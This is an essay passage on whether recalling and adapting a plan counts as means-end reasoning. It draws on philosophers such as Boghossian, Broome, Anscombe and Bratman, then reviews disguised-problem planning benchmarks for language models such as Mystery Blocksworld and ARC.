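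Merely recalling a plan isn't reasoning. But a traveller who recalls the 7:15 train to the airport also settles on it and acts on it, and philosophers disagree about when that amounts to reasoning. If the railway cancels the train, she may wait on the platform anyway, take a fast bus instead, take a slow bus and change how she checks in, or work out a new route by tram and taxi. Her reason for waiting matters. She may not know about the cancellation, or she may have heard about it at breakfast and gone to the station anyway because she goes there every month.

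### Taking the plan to serve the end

According to Boghossian's taking condition, a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it for that reason. He gives the example of a depressive who thinks of how much suffering there is in the world whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun". The first thought may directly cause the second every time, but the depressive isn't making an inference, because he does not take his fun to be evidence of suffering. By the same condition, a traveller isn't making an inference if the word "airport" simply brings the 7:15 train to mind.

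Boghossian meant his condition to cover reasoning from beliefs to beliefs, and he explicitly set practical reasoning aside. Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, doubts that it extends to choosing means. Rain last night supports the conclusion that the streets are wet, but "I will be at the airport" does not support "I will take the train" in this way, and a person can choose a means without thinking that it does.

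For means-end reasoning, the traveller need only choose the train because she believes it will get her to the airport. In Broome's example, someone intends to raise money for famine relief, believes that running a sponsored marathon is the best means, and so comes to intend to run one. His belief about the means is one of his premises, but he needs no further belief about how his premises support his conclusion. Broome argues that such a belief would require concepts such as rationality and intention, and that children choose means to their ends before they have those concepts.

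Under this simpler form of the condition, building the new route is reasoning, because the traveller picks the tram and taxi for where they will take her. The change she makes with the slow bus is also reasoning, since she makes it in order to catch her flight. Picking the fast bus is reasoning if she remembers when it arrives and takes it because of that, but not if she picks it merely because buses and trains are both public transport.

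A traveller who goes to the platform without knowing that her train is cancelled can count as reasoning on Boghossian's account. He says that people need only judge their premises to be true, and she judges that the train is coming. A traveller who heard about the cancellation and went anyway does not count as reasoning, because she doesn't believe that the train will take her anywhere.

An ordinary morning, when the train is running and she takes it without thinking, is harder to classify. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) argues that quick, automatic inferences still involve a taking, but a tacit one. He compares this to unlocking a phone. People learn the steps explicitly and later perform them with their minds on other things, but they still know the steps, because they go back over them when something goes wrong. By this standard, a traveller who hears of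 the cancellation and immediately thinks "I need something that arrives before 8:30" was probably guided all along by the aim of arriving by then.

That is good evidence that her routine has a purpose, but weaker evidence that she makes an inference each month. Someone unlocking a phone knows what the button is for without concluding each time that she should press it. Boghossian's comparison shows how old knowledge can guide an action, and an old inference may guide action in the same way.

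Asking the traveller for her reasons would not settle the matter either. Boghossian rejects the idea that a belief counts as inferred if other beliefs caused it and the person would cite them when asked. He argues that a reason must have played a role when the belief was formed. What someone says later may be very good evidence of her reasons, but it cannot determine what they were. The same is true of the fire commander's later explanation of his choice of hose.

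### The regress

Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) raises a difficulty for the taking condition. The Tortoise accepts two premises and asks why he must accept the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles has him accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts it and asks again why he must accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a fourth premise, and the list never ends. So if taking premises to support a conclusion means adding another premise, nobody can ever infer anything.

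Gilbert Ryle used a similar argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that doing something intelligently means first thinking about how to do it. Thinking about how to do something is also something people do well or badly. If thinking well required earlier thinking, that earlier thinking would require still more before it, and nobody could ever start.

In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) illustrate the difficulty with a detective who believes that fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. He would normally infer that they support it from a general principle about fingerprints and the fact that these are the butler's. But that inference would need its own taking, which would need another inference. Boghossian replies that some takings come from intuition, when it simply strikes the thinker that one thing follows from another.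 He adds that a taking can guide a person without a further inference, as a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left guides her stroke.

The regress applies to planning from scratch as much as to recall. The traveller who builds a new route has to think of the tram at some point, and she cannot first have inferred that she should think of it. So the fact that a plan simply came to mind can't be enough to show that recalling it isn't reasoning.

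Ryle distinguished mere habit from intelligent skill. In mere habit, he held, each performance copies the one before, while a person exercising a skill goes on learning from what she does. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark does not move by blind habit, because he is ready for emergencies and tests his footing. A regular traveller could be like the mountaineer or merely repeating herself, and we may not be able to tell which until a train is cancelled.

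### Following a rule

In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), Broome proposed that a person reasons when she operates on the contents of her conscious attitudes, following a rule, and so arrives at a new attitude. The traveller starts with an intention to be at the airport and a belief that the bus is now the best way there, and ends with an intention to take the bus.

On Broome's account, to follow a rule a person must behave in line with it, the result must seem right to her relative to the rule, and she must recognise that a check could show it to be wrong. Someone who answers "54" from memory when asked for nine sixes is following the rule of multiplication. She can check her answer by recalling it again or by taking 6 from 60, whereas someone who picks a number at random has nothing to check.

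If an answer that comes straight from memory can count as following a rule, so can a recalled plan. Suppose the traveller asks herself how to reach the airport in time, and the 7:15 train comes to mind. If she regards it as the right answer and recognises that checking the timetable could show that she is wrong, she meets Broome's standard for following a rule. If the word "airport" merely makes her think of the train, she does not meet it, because she has no answer to check.

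Broome intends his standard to count even bad reasoning as reasoning. He claims that someone could reason from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the snow will melt" to "I hear trumpets", provided she derived the conclusion by following a rule. By that standard, a traveller who follows the rule "when one kind of public transport fails, take another" is reasoning when she decides to take the bus, even if she doesn't consider when it arrives. But this is not means-end reasoning, because she doesn't reason from any belief about reaching the airport. Similarly, CHEF substituted broccoli for green beans by applying a rule about ingredients.

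Following a rule also does not require a purpose. Broome mentions a person who avoids stepping on the lines in the pavement without seeing any reason to. The traveller who heard about the cancellation may be following a rule in this way. Going to the station is correct by the rule "on flight days, go to the station", but it does not help her catch her flight.

In *What is Reasoning?*, McHugh and Way (2017) object that a person can follow rules for changing her attitudes without reasoning. One of their examples is someone who, for a laugh, follows the rule of believing whatever occurs to her. The equivalent for plans would be adopting whichever one comes to mind. They propose that reasoning also has to aim at getting things right, which for beliefs means truth and for intentions means choosing something worth doing. The thinker need not have this aim in mind, but it has to regulate what she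 does. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch will not form the intention to go if going would mean leaving somebody to die.

On this view, a traveller can reason with a recalled plan if she would give it up on learning that it no longer works. The traveller who heard the news and went anyway was not guided by the aim of getting it right, at least that morning. Whether the traveller who carelessly switched to the bus was reasoning depends on how she would have responded if someone had told her that it arrives at noon. If nothing happens to test how they would respond, two travellers could have the same conscious thoughts and make the same journey while only one of them was reasoning.

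McHugh and Way's account is also disputed. They say it explains, without the taking condition, what is wrong with reasoning in a way one believes to be bad. Hlobil (2018), in *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough*, finds that explanation unsatisfying.

### Inferring without knowing why

Boghossian requires that people who reason are aware, or can become aware, of why they move from one belief to another. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, drops this requirement. In one of her examples, a customer waiting in a post office concludes that the clerk is kind. He is responding to her tone of voice, her expressions and how she handles the packages, but he couldn't say that he is. Siegel calls this an inference because his conclusion is well or badly founded depending on the information he responded to.

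A traveller who takes the fast bus on a hunch may have inferred that it will get her there, even if she can't explain the hunch. Whether she has depends on whether she is responding to information, such as having seen that bus arrive early on other mornings. Siegel contrasts this with association, as when someone sees the sky growing dark and remembers to buy lightbulbs simply because darkness makes him think of light. He is responding to the idea of darkness, not to the fact that it is getting dark. For the same reason, being reminded of the train by the word "airport" is not inference.

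Siegel's contrast between inferring from information and bypassing it fits the traveller who ignores the news. A person may know that a café closes on Mondays and still plan to have lunch there on a Monday. Siegel also cites a virtual-reality experiment in which people took tall yellow blocks off a moving belt and set them aside. Some blocks shrank after being picked up, but many participants still put them with the tall ones. Siegel presumes that they saw the change, since they were looking straight at the block, but says they did not respond to it. The traveller likewise goes wrong by not letting the announcement affect what she does next. Recalling the train is not her mistake, since any regular passenger would recall it.

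Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, offer another undemanding account. They hold that inference at its core consists of transitions between mental representations, guided by rules built into the cognitive system, and that such transitions are enough for an implicit taking. Recalling the train would qualify if the traveller's thought moved from her goal to the train by such a rule, but not if it moved only by a learned link between the two ideas.

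### The order of purposes in an action

All these accounts describe something that happens in the thinker's mind. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe used the practical syllogism for a different purpose. She distinguished intentional actions by the kind of "Why?" question that applies to them. Her main example is a man moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he could say that he is working a pump, that he is pumping to fill the water tank of a house, and that he is filling the tank to poison the people inside with water he knows is contaminated.

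Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that these answers run in the reverse order to reasoning from end to means. A person planning the murder would start with the poisoning and work back to the pump. Anscombe thought it absurd to suppose people usually go through such steps in their minds. For her, the practical syllogism describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". Frey (2023) develops this idea, arguing that in a typical intentional action the agent's practical thought and reasoning unite the separate parts into a whole, and that the practical syllogism shows what good the action achieves.

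If the traveller is asked why she is walking to the station while following a recalled plan, she will say that she is catching the 7:15 to get to the airport. She would give the same answer if she had worked out the route an hour ago. So a recalled plan can have the same order of purposes as a new one. Every traveller who takes a bus to reach the airport also has purposes ordered in this way.

Anscombe's account counts a great deal of unthinking rote behaviour as means-end reasoning, but not all of it. The traveller who doesn't know about the cancellation qualifies, because she is waiting for a train in order to reach the airport and is simply mistaken. If asked why she is at the station, the traveller who heard the news can't say that she is there to catch the train, because she knows there isn't one. If she says that she just always comes here, she has given the sort of answer that Anscombe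 allows for something done for no particular reason. Her walk to the station may then be intentional without being a means to anything.

Whether recalling a plan out of habit should count as reasoning depends on what a habit is. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in Action*, describes habitual action as repeated and automatic, meaning that the person doesn't deliberate or try, but still under her control, so that she is responsible for it. On that description, a routine can be as purposeful as any other action. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, start instead from a description of habits as learned behaviours that are triggered directly by cues in the surroundings and do not respond to short-term changes in goals.

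Everyday talk of habits covers both descriptions. *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006) gives the examples of putting the kettle on in the morning through force of habit and missing a turning by driving straight on out of habit. Putting the kettle on has an obvious purpose, but missing the turning defeats the driver's purpose. A change of goal could help show which kind of habit the traveller has. Suppose the airline cancels her flight but the train runs as usual. If she knows this and still walks to the station, she is probably following the routine without the goal.

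Peter Railton, in his work on fluent action, and Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012), defend unplanned action with an argument like Ryle's. They point out that deliberating is itself something people do, so if acting for a reason always required deliberating first, people would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. People must therefore be able to act for reasons without deliberating first. Hornett (2021), in *Familiar Paths*, goes further and argues that habits have some bearing on the reasons for which people act.

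But the regress argument shows only that some undeliberated actions are done for reasons, not which ones. Valaris (2020), in *Reasoning, Defeasibility, and the Taking Condition*, shows that an observer may have little to go on in telling inference from habit. Jacinta hears the doorbell and comes to believe that Amit is home. She ends up with the same belief whether she inferred it or formed it out of sheer habit.

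Anscombe's account therefore doesn't refute the taking condition. A person's action can be a means to her end, with every step in place, even when she infers nothing. Recalling a plan may not be an inference, but it doesn't follow that the traveller isn't taking the train as a means.

### Plans that stay settled

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains why people would want to act on old decisions without reopening them. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves, so they settle some matters in advance. Their plans are usually partial. Someone may decide to fly on Tuesday and leave open how she will get to the airport. Once people have settled on a plan, they tend not to reconsider it, they rule out options that conflict with it, and they still have to find the means to carry it out. Means-end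 coherence is Bratman's name for the requirement that people fill in their plans with adequate means in time to act on them. He also discusses policies, which are general intentions about situations that recur.

The traveller's monthly train journey is naturally understood as a policy. On an ordinary morning she applies it without comparing the train with a taxi. This needn't be irrational, since comparing them every month would take time and seldom change the result. She reasoned about which route to take when she adopted the policy, so now she only has to recognise that today is a flight day.

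When the railway cancels the train, her plan has a gap. She still intends to be at the airport and knows she needs a way to get there, so means-end coherence requires her to find one. The rest of the plan limits her options. The fast bus fits with checking in her case before 8:30, so she can keep everything else. The slow bus conflicts with that step, so she has to give up one or the other. In Bratman's theory, means-end reasoning ordinarily consists of adapting a plan in this way.

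Even the new route fits this description. The traveller discards the old journey but keeps the flight, the date and the need to arrive on time, which she settled earlier. She keeps less of the old plan than when she takes a bus, but she is still filling in a larger plan. To plan entirely from scratch, she would have to reconsider the trip itself and perhaps her job.

Bratman judges a failure to reconsider partly by the habit behind it. A habit of leaving settled plans alone may be reasonable even if it sometimes leads to mistakes, and this excuses the traveller who had no reason to expect a cancellation. It does not excuse the traveller who knew about the cancellation, because Bratman requires people's plans to be consistent with their beliefs, and she is following a plan that she believes cannot be carried out.

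Bratman denies that deciding to do something is itself a reason to do it. If it were, a person could make a foolish plan sensible simply by adopting it. So the traveller's reasons for taking the 7:15 must be whatever made it a good choice originally, which the traveller may have forgotten.

### Can memory keep a plan justified?

In "Content Preservation" (1993), Tyler Burge argues that a person near the end of a long proof can rely on her memory of earlier results without adding a premise about herself, such as "I remember proving this earlier". Memory keeps each result available together with the justification it already had. Planning depends on memory in the same way. Someone building a new route must remember that the taxi takes ten minutes while she works out the tram. If relying on a remembered result meant she wasn't reasoning, even the clearest case of planning from scratch would not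 be reasoning.

Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) discusses reasons that a person has forgotten. People rarely keep track of why they came to believe something, and Harman thinks they would be wrong to try, because the records would clutter their minds. He holds that a person may keep a belief until she comes to believe that her reasons for it were no good. The traveller can therefore be justified in believing that the 7:15 is the best way to the airport long after she has forgotten comparing it with anything else.

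This helps only so far, because plans differ from proofs. A theorem stays true, but the traveller's belief about the train can become false if the timetable changes. Forgetting a reason also matters more when she has to change something. If she remembers that she must arrive by 8:30 but not that the desk stops taking cases then, she can't see that carrying her case through security would solve the problem of the slow bus. She would be like Novick and Holyoak's students, who remembered a method but not why the adding came last.

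Burge extends his argument to what people learn from each other. He holds that a person who understands what someone presents to her as true is entitled to accept it, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Her knowledge then rests partly on the other person's justification, even if she never learns what it is. If a colleague tells the traveller that the 7:15 reaches the airport in good time, she may justifiably believe it. If she then takes the train for that reason, she makes her own short means-end inference from a premise that somebody else worked out.

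She has not made her colleague's inference, since only he compared the trains. The justification for a plan can therefore pass to someone who did not reason it out. But that justification is limited, because her colleague vouched only for the journey as a whole in normal conditions. If the train is cancelled, his word gives her no reason to keep the walk to the station. CHEF's chocolate soufflé went wrong in this way.

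### The machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block described the extreme case of borrowed thinking in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. The machine seems intelligent from outside, but Block held that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. The list would be far too long to exist, but Block claimed only that such a machine is conceivable, which is enough to show that sensible behaviour alone does not make something intelligent.

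A machine could plan for Blocksworld in the same way, using a table that lists a plan for each pair of starting and finishing arrangements. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements when the gripper is empty, so the table would need 13 × 13 = 169 entries. Four blocks would need 5,329 entries, and ten about 3.5 quadrillion. A person could be justified in believing that the table's plans work, much as she can be justified in trusting a printed timetable. The machine would have inferred nothing, because it has no belief that a step will bring about the goal and no aim of getting the answer right.

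Adaptation lets a planner cover more problems with fewer stored plans, but that alone doesn't turn lookup into reasoning. A table with one entry for "any vegetable" is shorter than a table with an entry for each vegetable, but a machine reads both in the same way. How a change gets into the plan matters more. When block D is in the way, a planner that records preconditions adds a step to move it because the goal requires that step in this situation. A machine using a table finds another entry, for the arrangement with D on top, and repeats what somebody once worked out.

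How much adaptation adds therefore depends on its kind. Renaming blocks or swapping one vegetable for another by rule adds little, but working out what a failed step was for and finding something else that does the same job differs substantially from what Block's machine does.

Boghossian would not call even that inference. He excludes machine inferences because we hold the machines' designers, builders or users responsible for the reasoning, not the machines themselves. But this excludes SPA both when it plans a tower from scratch and when it reuses a plan, so his account can't be used to separate machines that retrieve plans from machines that make them.

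### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | Recalling a plan and keeping it | Changing a recalled plan |
|---|---|---|
| Boghossian, extended to choosing means | Only if she takes the plan to serve her end, at least tacitly | Yes, if she makes the change for that reason |
| Broome | Yes, if she follows a rule and recognises that she could be wrong | Yes, even if the rule is a bad one |
| McHugh and Way | Yes, if the aim of getting it right guides her | Yes, on the same condition |
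| Siegel | Yes, if she responds to information and not just to an association | Yes, on the same condition |
| Anscombe | Yes, as an order of purposes, whether or not she infers anything | Yes, in the same sense |
| Bratman | Mostly no, since the reasoning came earlier | Yes, as the ordinary case |
| Burge and Harman | Not as new reasoning, though the plan can stay justified | Not directly addressed |

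The new route can count as reasoning on every account in the table, and it also has the order Anscombe describes. The traveller who goes to the platform knowing there is no train does no means-end reasoning on any of these accounts, though she might meet Broome's loose standard for following a rule. Block's machine does not reason when it looks up a plan, even a changed one.

The main disagreement is about the ordinary morning, and part of it is over when the reasoning has to happen. Bratman can say that the traveller reasoned when she adopted her policy, while Boghossian would look for a taking that guides her now. If only a new inference counts as reasoning, it is plausible that she does not reason when she recalls a plan and keeps it. That is much harder to defend when the bus is slow and she changes how she checks in because the old way would no longer get her onto the plane.

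## What do tests with disguised problems show about how language models plan?

A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes a plan a word or part of a word at a time. It does not hold a list of plans the way Block's machine holds a list of conversations. But Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that its plans still come from something close to memory. To test this, his group renamed the actions in simple planning problems, which removed the familiar wording but kept the structure. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. The strongest model in a recent test of this kind, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026, solved only about 6% fewer problems when they were disguised.

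### Approximate retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) calls what language models do "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns records exactly as stored, a language model reconstructs likely text from patterns in its training data, so it may blend several plans and isn't guaranteed to reproduce any of them.

Kambhampati accepts that such guesses are often right, but says a right answer can come from memory. His example is the interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates had to think about it, but later ones had probably read the answer in a list of interview questions. He argues that finding a shortcut to an answer is not reasoning unless you can "establish from first principles that your hunch is actually correct".

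A system that retrieves plans could still meet this condition, which is about checking them. Kambhampati built such a system, PRIAR, with Hendler. He thinks that language models retrieve plans and can't check them, which is narrower than claiming that retrieval rules out means-end reasoning.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can’t Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, point out that a language model takes the same time to produce each word however hard the question is. Working out the answer to a hard problem should take longer, so they conclude that the model can't be working it out. They also cite experiments in which GPT-4 tried to colour a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers and tried again, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones.

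The same paper distinguishes knowing about plans from assembling one. Language models know a great deal about what actions do and how people usually combine them. But for a plan to be executable, its steps also must not interfere with each other. A model's plan for a wedding may look complete only because nobody tries to carry it out exactly as written.

Kambhampati's group gave GPT-3 further training on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with solutions, and it then solved about 20% of a test set. He says that better results from such training would only show that the model had turned planning into a memory task. This makes his thesis hard to test, since he could attribute any gain from training to better memory. Evidence against it would have to come from problems where memory is little help.

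### Renaming the blocks

Changing the names in a problem makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan using only formal descriptions of the actions. If a language model worked out its plans from the rules, renaming should not affect it much either. In a talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati set out the rules of Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the vocabulary of blocks with unrelated words:

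| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up | Attack |
| Put down | Succumb |
| Stack | Overcome |
| Unstack | Feast |
| Has a clear top | Province |
| Is on the table | Planet |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| Is in the hand | Pain |
| Is on top of | Craves |

One problem is to put A on C when C is already on B. In the disguised version, the starting facts include "province A", "planet A", "province C", "harmony" and "C craves B". The goal is "A craves C" and "C craves B".

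The rules allow an attack on A if "province A", "planet A" and "harmony" are true. The attack makes those three facts false and makes "pain A" true. Overcoming A from C needs "province C" and "pain A", and makes "A craves C" true. So the plan for making "A craves C" true is to attack A and then overcome A from C. These steps match "pick up A, stack A on C", but someone could find them from the rules without thinking of blocks.

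Other versions use random strings of letters, which have no ordinary meaning that could mislead a model.

### How well do recent models do?

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared language models with classical planners on 360 problems from eight domains, and later updated the paper with newer models. The domains include Blocksworld, an elevator delivering passengers, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The researchers generated new problems to reduce the risk that the models had already seen the answers. Each model had one attempt per problem and could not use other software. The validator VAL checked every plan.

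Kambhampati's group had mostly used problems with at most five blocks and 16 steps. The new Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Corrêa and colleagues also made a second version of every problem, in which random strings replaced all the names. These are the numbers solved out of 360:

| System | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |
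| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the strongest classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

All the models except GPT-4.1 are reasoning models, trained to write out long intermediate working before they answer. This weakens the argument about time, because a reasoning model can write more words for a harder problem, even though each word still takes the same time. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more on the disguised problems than on the originals, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words).

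Results varied widely between domains. With the original names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making and serving sandwiches, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Gemini solved fewer than the planner in Sokoban (15 against 22) and in directing planetary rovers (16 against 31). According to Corrêa and colleagues, the models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats. A long plan is therefore not always hard to produce. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem, but much of a plan like that can consist of fetching and delivering one passenger after another.

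The models also use far more computing power. They needed large clusters of specialised chips, while the classical planners had 30 minutes on a single processor core for each problem and solved many in seconds. Any working plan counted in the comparison, but Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

Smaller models still lag behind. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (March 2026), Göbel, Lorang and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, chosen for its low cost, on 102 Blocksworld problems from past planning competitions. In one condition, the model wrote a whole plan and started again if the plan was invalid. In the other, it used software tools to carry out one action at a time in a simulator and see the result, and it could return to the start. Each method had three minutes per problem. The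 model solved 65 problems (63.7%) by writing whole plans and 68 (66.7%) with the tools. Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved 87 (85.3%).

On the 49 problems that every method solved, the model's plans were usually shorter than those of a version of Fast Downward that keeps improving its plan until time runs out. The plans were no shorter when the model could see the result of each action. Göbel and colleagues suggest that the model was recalling near-optimal solutions from its training data. That is possible because the problems were published, but the model may instead have used a good general strategy. Göbel and colleagues did not test renamed problems, and they say that testing their explanation requires experiments that vary how familiar the domain is.

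### GPT-4 and o1

Kambhampati's group reported much worse results in 2023 and 2024. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives scores on 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems and disguised "Mystery" versions of them. GPT-4 solved 210 of the ordinary problems (about 35%) and one of the disguised ones. Llama 3.1 405B, the best at the ordinary problems, solved 376 of them but only five of the disguised ones. Seeing one solved example first helped some models with the disguised problems, but none reached 5%.

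OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, released in September 2024, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of a version with random strings. Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in each version, in about a quarter of a second each. OpenAI's model did much worse on longer problems, solving 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps.

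As a result, Valmeekam and colleagues said that o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner", though they still regarded earlier language models as "approximate retrievers". Their description of o1 was partly a guess, because OpenAI had not explained how it worked. Even so, the general claims Kambhampati made about language models earlier in 2024 no longer describe his group's view of reasoning models.

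The older kind of model still struggles with disguised problems. *GenePlan* (2026) used GPT-4o models to write general solutions, each meant to solve every problem in a domain. Removing the names from the problem descriptions severely reduced the models' ability to write working solutions.

### Why might a disguise make a model fail?

A model that solves a problem but fails the disguised version may have a suitable plan stored but fail to retrieve it when the wording changes, just as the doctor's problem did not remind students of the general. It may instead have recognised the problem but failed to adapt the old plan to the new names. Or it may have used no stored plan, tried to plan from the rules, and lost track of what the odd names meant, much as people struggled when monsters and globes replaced the discs of the Tower of Hanoi.

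GPT-4's sharp drop in performance on Mystery Blocksworld fits all of these explanations, but it rules out the possibility that GPT-4 solved the ordinary problems by a reliable method that doesn't depend on names, like a classical planner's.

Random strings help to separate the explanations because they have no everyday meaning that could mislead the model. Kambhampati reported in his talk that GPT-4 solved none of 600 such problems without an example and 12 when given one, so misleading meanings can't have been the only cause of its failure. But a model may find random strings harder to keep track of than real words, so the test does not rule out trouble with names in general.

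Telling the model how a problem has been disguised tests retrieval more directly. Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 which Mystery word stood for which Blocksworld word, and it still solved only 10% of the problems. That should be compared with its 35% on ordinary problems, since the key could not be expected to raise its score beyond that. GPT-4 had been told the problem was about blocks, so the remaining explanations are that it could not convert its plans from one vocabulary to the other, or that it lost track of the names while doing so. Valmeekam and colleagues note that language models are good at translation, and they take the result as evidence that GPT-4 could not combine translating with planning.

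In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, the same 300 four-block puzzles in 15 versions that differed only in their names. The model solved 96% of the puzzles with ordinary names and between 5% and 47% with disguised names, depending on the names used.

QwQ did worst when the new words made sense together, such as gardening terms, court case terms, or pairs like "open" and "close". It did better with unrelated words. The puzzles were identical apart from the words, so some of the failures must have come from the wording rather than from a lack of planning ability.

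Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined how QwQ handled the names internally. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers that depends on the context. As QwQ worked on a puzzle, its representation of "attack" became more like its representations of the words that meant "pick up" in other disguises. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens.

The researchers then copied representations from late in successful attempts into early parts of attempts at other puzzles. In the best case, accuracy rose from 33% to 43%, but the average gains were small. Adding random noise at an early stage of the model's processing also helped somewhat, which suggests that weakening a word's usual meaning was useful in itself. QwQ therefore seems to have worked out what the new names meant partly during the attempt, instead of relying entirely on its existing associations with them.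 The experiment covers only one model and one domain.

### What does success on a disguised problem show?

A model that solves a newly generated problem probably didn't remember the exact plan, especially if the problem has hundreds of blocks, but it could have remembered a general strategy. Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld problems with a well-known one, putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. A model that already knows this strategy only has to adapt it to each problem.

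A disguise prevents this only if the model doesn't recognise the original problem. When Kharlapenko and colleagues disguised Blocksworld with random strings, QwQ explicitly identified the puzzle. It then wrote about 2,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for typical solutions under the other disguises. The researchers suspect that some version of the disguised puzzle was in its training data. Random strings carry less information than misleading words, but they hid the problem from QwQ less well.

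Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate working and found that it also regularly identified the disguised versions of Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport (delivering packages by vehicle) and Floortile (robots painting a floor) from their structure. It never identified the other four domains. Disguising the problems reduced the number it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the other four. If recalled recipes accounted for most of its success, the drop should have been far larger in the domains it did not identify. On the disguised problems in those domains, it solved slightly more than Scorpion Maidu did (134 against 129).

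This is the best evidence from these tests that the model does not succeed by recalling a domain's usual recipe. But the model's written working may not mention everything that influenced its answer, and the model may have used more general recipes, such as dealing with one passenger or one package at a time, which it can apply without knowing the domain's name. Planning from scratch would mean using no such recipes. People rarely plan that way, and it is hard to see how a test of this kind could show that a model had.

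A model can meet Kambhampati's own condition without planning from scratch, by confirming that a recalled plan will work. A correct plan is only indirect evidence that the model did this. A plan of several hundred steps is valid only if every step is possible when its turn comes, so the model must have either kept track of where things were or followed a routine that keeps each step possible. But it was VAL that found the plans valid, which does not show that the model checked them.

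Problems with no solution test more directly whether a model can check a plan, because any plan it offers for one is wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. o1-preview said that 27% of them were impossible, wrote a complete plan for 54%, and gave an empty plan for the rest. With random strings, it identified only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. In 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, working with the simulator, similarly gave up on six problems as unsolvable, though it had solved four of them by writing whole plans. By Kambhampati's standard, o1-preview could solve nearly all the ordinary small problems without reliably telling whether a plan would work. Corrêa and colleagues used only solvable problems, so their results do not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro can tell.

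### Fetching a program or composing one

The AI researcher François Chollet created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first of these tests in December 2024, he wrote that earlier language models worked like a store of small programs absorbed from human writing. The model fetched the program that matched the prompt and applied it to the new input. Solving an unfamiliar problem requires combining stored pieces into a new program. Chollet thought o3 did this by searching through possible lines of reasoning, though he was speculating about how it worked.

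Chollet's contrast concerns whether the system made something new, while Kambhampati's concerns whether it can tell that its answer is correct. A system could compose a new plan without noticing that it doesn't work, or retrieve an old one and check every step. Chollet also expects the system to use stored pieces, so composing a program in his sense is not planning from scratch. SPA similarly combines remembered steps with new ones when it extends an old tower.

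The ARC tests use unfamiliar tasks, which are meant to make stored programs less useful. In the first, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places the solver in small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the environments.

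In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, where a model has to find the rule behind a few grids. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in environments whose rules they have to learn by acting, and the leading models scored below 1% on it when it came out. Progress on the first kind of task had therefore not carried over to the second, though newer models have since scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3.

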